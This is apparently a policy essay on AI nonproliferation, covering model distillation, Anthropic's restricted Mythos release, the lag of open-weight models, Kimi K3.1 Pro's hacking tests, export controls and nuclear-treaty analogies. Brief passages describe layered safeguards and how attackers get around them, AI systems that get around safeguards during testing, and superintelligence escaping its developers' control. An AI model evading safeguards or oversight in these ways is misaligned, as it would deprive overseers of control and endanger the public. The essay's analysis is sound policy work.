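Developers' terms of use forbid training copies of their models on the models' outputs. Developers also close suspicious accounts and hide the intermediate reasoning that would be most useful to a copier. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so it's hard to block such accounts without blocking real customers.

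A model trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation, may lack abilities that those outputs don't show. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested how well AI models could exploit software flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The technology site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. That would make sense, because American developers try to block requests for attack code, so a company copying their models would collect little of it. But Moonshot's next model, released three months later, was much better at hacking.

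Researchers who change jobs take less information with them than a stolen file contains, but they know which methods worked and which wasted months. The nuclear precedent is worrying. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

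Background checks, limits on travel and contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor could help keep know-how from spreading. But California, where many of the leading American developers are based, refuses to enforce almost all such contracts. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a rival country might press a researcher visiting family there to reveal secrets before being allowed to leave. Yet they also want the United States to make immigration easier for AI scientists, because they think it gains more from foreign talent than it loses through leaks. This know-how is mostly useful to organisations that already have many chips, so it is more likely to help a rival power or a rich third state than a terrorist group.

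### Paying customers and the limited release of Mythos

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch how customers use the model. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal activity looks related to weapons.

If three such layers each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. An attacker who could try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the developer closed the account after ten attempts, the chance would be about 1%. This is a good reason to check customers' identities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The developer could then give fuller access to a virologist with a legitimate need and cut off anyone who kept trying to get around the safeguards.

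In practice the layers' mistakes are probably related, since a trick that fools one filter may fool another, and a banned customer can buy someone else's account. A trusted expert may also be dangerous. An identity check would have approved Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When it announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to 11 named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were supposed to find and repair flaws before criminals had similar tools. In May, Lawder reported for Reuters that the US Treasury was working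 with the country's largest banks to make sure they patched their systems, and planned to do the same with smaller banks.

All 11 named partners were American. Abroad, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test the model. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

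Foreign companies benefited indirectly whenever Microsoft or Apple fixed a flaw in a product they used. But a bank in Brazil or Indonesia could not use Mythos to check its own software unless Anthropic let it in. This was a small-scale version of a policy of giving the most capable AI only to responsible holders. Anthropic, a private company, decided who counted as responsible, and its choices favoured American firms, partly because they make so much of the world's software.

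### How far behind are open-weight models?

None of these checks works once a model's weights are public, so how long a restricted release can delay the spread of a model's capabilities depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model was released.

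Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a ban on open release that covered only American companies would not affect the best open models. Raschka found that several earlier flagship models were also roughly two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek R1 in 2025 (130 days). From these figures, the lag doesn't appear to be steadily growing or disappearing.

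Independent testers find that open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall lag of four months for the first part of 2026, but six to seven months in hacking as of October. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can prepare for public ones, deliberately or not. Laboratories may also have stronger models that they haven't released. The gap between the best AI in existence and the best that anyone can download is therefore likely to be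 more than three months, but unlikely to be much more than a year.

The lag also limits Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time governments have to prepare before terrorists can download a dangerous ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to release a strong general model while limiting its hacking skills. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training because it didn't want the release to extend what freely available models could do.

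Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the version without the cuts was 57 points better than K3, and the cuts removed less than 10 of those points. Most of the improvement probably came from better programming in general. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong, test the guess and try again, and a programmer fixing the flaw does much the same.

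Moonshot achieved its stated aim on this test. With the cuts, its model came in slightly behind DeepSeek's, which it would otherwise have overtaken. But the cuts did little for safety, because an attacker could download DeepSeek's slightly stronger model instead. Someone with a collection of attack code could also train K3.1 Pro further and perhaps restore what Moonshot had left out.

British testers found that the released model was still very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Kimi matched the June version of Anthropic's restricted model on three simulated company networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), each successful attack cost about $42, so the cost of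 running such a large model is no real obstacle.

Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview in April, and Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model in November. Defenders therefore had at most about seven months before anyone could download such a model.

Seven months is useful only if fixes reach users in time, and a published fix can help an attacker. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. If defenders use a restricted model to find many flaws at once, they will also publish many fixes at once, and users who update slowly may be in more danger than before.

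### A ban on open-weight virology models

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of models above certain levels of ability. Their main example is a model as good as an expert virologist. Developers could still build such a model and offer it to vetted customers. The proposal is based on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which rival states accepted that biological weapons were too hard to control to be worth having.

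The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. This ban would be easier to monitor because a company can't publish weights in secret. But by the time other governments noticed a violation, people would have downloaded the model, so the ban would work only if someone tested models before release. It would also need China's support, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

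The harder problem is deciding what counts as expert. In April 2025, a month after the paper appeared, researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other organisations published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that lag also applied to biology, open-weight models passed PhD-level experts on these tasks by about August 2026.

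On a literal reading, then, the ban may already be too late for the first models it was meant to cover. But making a pathogen takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as good answers to questions. Governments could set a higher threshold, such as evidence that a model helps novices complete real laboratory work. That would fit the danger better, but a study to test for it takes months, and developers release new models every few weeks.

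Removing dangerous material from training may work better in biology than it did for Kimi's hacking skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of later training on such texts, and its other abilities hardly suffered. This may be because knowledge about particular pathogens is easier to separate from general skill than hacking is from programming. But the model was hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

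With filtering, a ban could target a few abilities and leave most open-weight models alone. That may be the only kind of ban with a chance of being adopted in the United States. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open software and welcomed the decision.

### China's draft export controls

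On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse.

One of the draft's two large exemptions is for foreigners who use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft does cover deploying the model overseas, so a Chinese company might need permission to install its model in a Malaysian data centre, while Malaysian customers could go on using the same model over the internet. Remote use keeps the weights under the developer's control, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos does, but Anthropic also limits who the customers are, and the draft does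 not.

The other exemption covers technology already made public through open-source releases or published papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

The government could use even a simplified licence to stop the release of a model it considered too dangerous, including one with expert skill in virology, or to keep a commercially valuable model at home. Nothing in the draft's first weeks suggests that Beijing wants to end open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared.

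## What would excluded states lose, and what could they do?

As long as companies such as Moonshot publish their best models, an excluded state can download AI that is only months behind the best on sale. It would lose much more from exclusion if those releases stopped, or if one of the leading powers built superintelligence and didn't share it.

How much an excluded state loses also depends on what it is barred from doing. It might give up building the most dangerous models but keep buying AI services from abroad, much as countries that don't make airliners still use them. It would lose more if the leading powers also refused to sell it those services.

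| What is at stake | If the state may not build | If it may not use foreign services either |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Profits and taxes from AI developers | Higher productivity across the whole economy |
| Defence | Independence from a supplier in wartime | The means to match an enemy with better AI |
| Science | Direct study of how the most advanced models work | AI's help with research in every field |
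| A say over the risk | Control over how a developer manages it | Also the influence of a large customer |

As an invented example, suppose an economy with the best AI grows by 4% a year and one without it by 2%. After ten years of exclusion, a country's economy would be 18% smaller than it could have been. If the country instead got the same AI six months late, its economy would be only about 1% smaller. If the best AI raised growth to 10% a year, ten years of exclusion would make the economy more than 50% smaller, and a six-month delay would make it about 4% smaller.

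A country might do well without making AI, as long as it can count on being able to buy it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small share of the benefits. Much of what AI needs to be useful, such as factories and customers, is outside the United States.

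Even a short delay could be dangerous in defence, where a country's AI has to be as good as its enemy's. In June 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the most capable models "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare", as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

Access to AI services would give a country little say over the most serious danger, which is that an American or Chinese project loses control of a superintelligence. People in Kenya and Peru could then die along with everyone else, even though their governments never agreed to the risk.

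### The nuclear bargain

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), got two main promises in return. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

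The five kept the promise about technology better than the one about disarmament. About 30 countries now produce nuclear power. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of the cuts came from the United States and Russia after the Cold War, and none of the five has given up its weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration with the five.

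The two promises were only part of why so many countries accepted the treaty. Members also gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build a bomb, and countries such as Japan and West Germany had American protection. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* adds a simpler reason why only nine states have nuclear weapons: almost all the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided they didn't want them.

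Nearly every government wants AI, but many may not want a superintelligence that its makers might fail to control. A narrow ban on building one could therefore be easier to accept than a ban on all advanced AI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer make renewal depend on disarmament. They can still leave with three months' notice. An AI agreement that had to be renewed every few years would give excluded states more bargaining power than a permanent one.

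### What could the leading powers offer?

In an AI version of the Nonproliferation Treaty's bargain, the leading powers would guarantee other states access to safe services and limit their own most dangerous projects. The halt that MIRI proposes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrain the United States and China more than Article VI of the treaty, which requires only talks. But those two countries would also be the only initial members of the council in charge. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join later.

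Useful technology is easier to separate from dangerous technology in nuclear power than in AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, as the dispute with Iran shows, but inspectors can measure the enrichment. With AI, one model can do both the useful and the dangerous work. Moonshot tried to publish a model that was strong at programming but weak at hacking, and the model turned out to be strong at both.

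The leading powers therefore couldn't share the weights of their most useful models without sharing dangerous abilities too. They could instead run the models in their own data centres, offer access as a service and watch for misuse. But a country relying on that service would lose it as soon as the owner switched it off, and couldn't stockpile years' worth in advance as it can with reactor fuel.

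### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

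American officials were worried about the models' hacking capabilities. But the order restricted access by nationality rather than by how dangerous the user was, so it treated a British hospital the same as a North Korean hacker. It also went further than most nonproliferation proposals, because it stopped close allies from even using the models.

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said "We are a trusted partner" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for more European control over AI (AI Frontiers,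 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Losing two new models for 18 days probably did little lasting damage. But it showed allies that the United States could cut them off without warning, and withdrawing the order left unclear when it might do so again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the regulatory environment "ad hoc" and reported that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request.

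A guarantee of access would be more believable if breaking it hurt the supplier. Forethought suggests that countries hosting American data centres could eventually demand their own kill switches for them. The United States could then cut off the service and the host could shut down the data centre, so each would have a reason to keep its word. But American companies might build elsewhere, and hackers might use the kill switches to shut down the data centres.

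### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think it is, and their essay for AI Frontiers gives three reasons.

AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry, and most of its military uses, such as planning and logistics, aren't weapons.

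AI also has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn expect smuggling, Chinese production and better algorithms to erode any control over them.

A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and having even an old one changes how other countries treat it. AI is more like the combustion engine, valuable in proportion to how well it works. If open-weight models are good enough for most business and military purposes, a country has less reason to obey rules about the best models, and controlling the few leading companies achieves less.

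They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is a good model for making AI services safe and reliable across borders, but it is poorly suited to stopping a government that wants a strategic monopoly, because aviation rules work mainly by keeping unsafe aircraft out of other countries' airspace.

Horowitz and Kahn make a strong case against treating all advanced AI like uranium, which would harm excluded countries most and add the least security. Their case is weaker against a rule that covers only superintelligence. They concede that superintelligence could have the all-or-nothing value of a bomb if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Building superintelligence would also probably take far more chips than a smuggler could move unnoticed.

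### What if the superpowers race?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines what would happen to everyone else if there were no bargain at all. It starts from the assumption that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and concentrates on cases in which progress is fast enough for AI to take over the main work of AI research. The country with the best AI then improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing until nobody can resist it. Each superpower can foresee this, so each one races, with heavy state support. The race ends in one of three ways:

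- One superpower wins and gains a decisive advantage over every other country.
- The developers lose control of their AI, which causes human extinction or leaves humanity permanently powerless.
- A superpower that expects to lose attacks the leader's AI programme, and a major war follows.

Middle powers, meaning countries such as Canada, France and South Korea that have some influence but can't match the superpowers, could neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. They might back one superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, that superpower would have to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that could no longer resist it. If the chances of those four steps were 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, the wager would have about a 27% chance of succeeding.

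Much of this bleak result comes from the paper's assumptions. It assumes that the leader's advantage always grows, so trailing countries cannot catch up by stealing or copying models, as they have so far. It also treats an attack on an AI programme as the start of a major war, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that limited sabotage, or the threat of it, would be enough. But the argument about the Vassal's Wager depends only on the assumption that the winner's advantage would be overwhelming. An ally could then rely only on the winner's goodwill, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described between rivals.

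The paper makes weaker predictions for a world in which AI stops improving before it can automate research. Even then, foreign companies might automate much of a middle power's economy, and its government would lose diplomatic leverage over the countries where those companies are based.

### Relying on an ally

Many countries are already making a milder version of the wager. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes states that commit fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. G42 first made a deal for Nvidia chips, and a huge data centre for the American Stargate project is now under construction in Abu Dhabi.

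Other states have joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and, since February 2026, India. The European Union was preparing to join when the June order cut Europeans off.

Countries may find it harder to stay neutral. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter that the US State Department planned to send to dozens of countries, telling them they couldn't join both an American-led AI coalition and China's AI framework. Qi and Yin (2026) describe the letter in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that called the plan "doomed to fail". An alliance gives a country better access than it would get alone, but if the country gives up its other suppliers, it has less to bargain with later.

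### Building AI at home

Nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission had proposed a plan to reduce this dependence. Nolan reports that it aims for about $490 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, and aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the plan "very feeble". The Commission hasn't confirmed where the money will come from. Spread evenly, the total would be $49 billion a year, less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2024.

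Europe's leading developer, the French company Mistral, is behind its American competitors. The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the expense, and prefers smaller, more efficient models. Such models would suit hospitals and offices better than armed forces. Segal doubts that even middle powers can achieve full control over AI, especially if advanced models begin to speed up AI research.

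A joint project looks more realistic than many national ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build advanced AI together. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, told Fortune that he didn't want a world with "two hegemons". But even if all third states joined, they would be short of compute. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Based on the shares Segal gives for May 2025, all other countries combined had about two-thirds as much compute as China and 13% as much as the United States.

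A joint project would still weaken nonproliferation, though much less than separate ones. If each holder of the most capable AI carried a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, adding a joint project as a third holder would raise the ten-year risk from 9.5% to 14%. Adding five separate national projects instead would raise it to 30%.

### Using Chinese models

A country that downloads a model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. The security executive Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies hurried to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models after the June order. Some public bodies had switched earlier. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme announced a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on Meta's Llama.

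China encourages this. It was courting other countries with open-source AI as it began talks with the United States in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The arrangement is cheap and hard to revoke, but it secures only models that are already public. Beijing could use its proposed export controls to stop later releases. An excluded country also needs chips to run the models, and most of the best chips are still American.

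American pressure can discourage the switch. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. But if the United States makes its services unreliable, more countries will adopt open-weight models. A nonproliferation policy that excludes allies could therefore increase demand for the models that are hardest to control.

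### Withholding chips and machines

A few excluded states control things the leading powers need, such as ASML's chipmaking machines in the Netherlands and TSMC's factories in Taiwan. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but that superpowers could probably develop their own supply chains in a handful of years. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona.

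A delay of that length might still be valuable. If leading projects normally doubled their compute every year, two years without new chips would leave them with a quarter of what they would have had. But China already can't buy the best machines or chips, so the United States would lose the most and China would gain ground.

The suppliers are also vulnerable. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, then suspended them within days. A week later the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers around the world ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.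 Although neither dispute concerned advanced AI chips, they show how hard it is for a small state to use this kind of leverage alone.

Forethought suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States if they lost access to American AI. It admits that this is far outside what governments would currently consider. The threat might win them access, but carrying it out would undo the chip controls.

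### Pressing for limits together

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up to the geopolitical model, recommends that middle powers sign a binding treaty without waiting for the superpowers to agree. The members would use trade restrictions to press both superpowers to stop developing superintelligence. The United States or China could undermine the treaty by offering each member a separate deal. If five countries controlled the essential supplies and each had an independent 90% chance of holding firm, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did.

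So far, governments have issued statements rather than used trade as leverage. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warns of AI systems that get around safeguards during testing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development.

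In November several governments also asked for access. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Together, the two statements resemble the nuclear bargain, with shared benefits and some restraint by the countries that have the most dangerous technology. But the signatories offer little in return, because they haven't promised not to build such AI themselves.

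Gideon Rachman is pessimistic about such efforts. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), however, argues that middle powers can preserve real choices if they act together, even though none can match either superpower alone.

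The Nonproliferation Treaty grew out of a proposal by Ireland, a small country with no nuclear programme and no leverage over either superpower. Ireland first proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The treaty followed in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had each decided that they wanted one.

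## Do the two strategies support or undermine each other?

The Cold War superpowers worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons while deterring each other, so a balance of power and nonproliferation can coexist. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two strategies also help each other. Their argument is strong where terrorists are concerned but weaker for chips and models, because many controls on these also hold back China, the country that is supposed to balance the United States.

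### How each strategy helps the other

Hendrycks and colleagues write that even a clear escalation ladder would have little value if "rogue regimes or extremist factions" acquired large numbers of AI chips. They therefore include measures against smuggling among those that keep deterrence by sabotage stable. With fewer groups holding large numbers of chips, each government also has fewer rivals to watch and fewer suspects after an attack.

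A balance of power could help nonproliferation in return. A government that fears domination will give its allies whatever makes them stronger, and it won't be choosy about its customers. It has less to lose by refusing allies and customers if it feels safe.

A single dominant power might prevent the spread of AI more effectively, since it wouldn't need a rival's cooperation. But the American monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't last. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. A monopoly on superintelligence might be much easier to enforce than the nuclear one was, so nonproliferation doesn't strictly need a balance of power. The better reason to combine the two strategies is that an attempt to gain a monopoly could start a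 war.

The shared interest is clearest with terrorists. In the Brookings essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups look for the least restrictive AI in either country. If American safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and Chinese safeguards stopped half, a well-informed group would use a Chinese model. So each country's protection depends on the other's safeguards. Chan also wants the two governments to have a hotline, in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack look like the other's work.

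James Fearon doubts that AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence. In his essay for Perry World House and RAND, he argues that the main threat is individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, nonproliferation is the more urgent strategy, and threats of sabotage are hardly needed to maintain the balance of power.

### Why did Cold War rivals collude?

Scholars have usually explained the Nonproliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed the treaty on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which the promises of nuclear technology and disarmament won most countries over. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to combine the two. In their account, the superpowers had to coerce a few determined states, but could do so only because most states complied willingly.

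*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) contains reviews of this theory by historians and political scientists. Coe and Vaynman use the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at other states' expense. In one well-known case, in August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed this, and South Africa abandoned the site under international pressure, though it later built six bombs.

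An example with invented numbers shows why the superpowers needed each other. Suppose that keeping one more state from the bomb is worth 6 to each superpower, and that coercing a determined state imposes a burden of 10. Neither superpower would bear this alone, but if they split it equally, each comes out ahead by 1. If one bears its half while the other secretly helps the state, the first loses 5 and gains nothing.

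The number of determined states matters just as much. If each superpower can spend at most 20, together they can coerce four states, so they couldn't stop ten that refused to comply. Countries that had complied because they expected their neighbours to might then stop, which would make enforcement even more expensive.

For the collusion to work, several conditions have to hold:

- Two superpowers can do most of the enforcement between them.
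- Most other states comply willingly.
- Each superpower believes that its own allies would cause it trouble if they had the technology.
- Neither superpower helps the states that the other is trying to coerce.

The superpowers took years to accept the third condition. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in helping selected allies. Both superpowers changed their minds after France and China got the bomb and became much less obedient.

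The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, isn't convinced. He thinks the superpowers came to terms mainly because each could now destroy the other, and because the Soviet Union was determined to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. This makes the balance of power a cause of nonproliferation, which helps the case for combining the two strategies. But Nuti also thinks both superpowers treated nonproliferation as a luxury. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union didn't criticise it, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said of his government's objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

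In both cases, a superpower tolerated proliferation because it wanted help against a rival. Coe and Vaynman still conclude that the treaty reduced proliferation substantially, and their data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or cheated on it support the theory. This history suggests that rivals can cooperate on nonproliferation for decades but make exceptions when the balance of power seems to require it.

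### Would the United States and China collude over AI?

AI meets the first condition fairly well, since the United States and China control most of the world's AI computing power. Other states would comply more willingly with a narrow ban, such as one on superintelligence, than with a ban on all advanced AI. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore supports narrow nonproliferation and predicts that a broad version would be too hard to enforce.

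Neither superpower seems to have decided that AI in its allies' hands is a problem. The United States is building a coalition around American chips and models, while China is courting other countries with open-weight models. In this respect, AI policy in 2026 looks more like nuclear policy in the 1950s than in 1968. A disobedient ally with powerful AI might change the superpowers' minds, but by then the technology would already have spread.

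The last condition looks weakest for pariah states, because a shared fear of terrorists doesn't automatically extend to small hostile states. North Korea is the kind of country that Hendrycks and colleagues want to exclude, but Russia needs it and China protects it. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, Petrovics (2026) writes that Russia and China now obstruct nonproliferation sanctions they once supported. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was supplying Russia with shells for the war in Ukraine. China, North Korea's treaty ally since 1961, abstained.

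AI would also be harder to police. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are nearly identical, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would also expose commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols to make military AI recognisable. Incentives for companies to join would include access to government contracts and markets.

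Such a cartel could make it easier to agree on limits on AI weapons. It would do less to stop a bid for superintelligence, because the project could take place inside a private company that builds ordinary commercial models. Even a truthful assurance that the work was civilian wouldn't reassure a rival that feared an intelligence recursion.

### Controls that also weaken the rival

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their chip controls at rogue actors, but their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that obtains AI chips under a valid licence and then illegally sends them to China. The example may only illustrate how smugglers work, but the large known and suspected smuggling cases do concern China.

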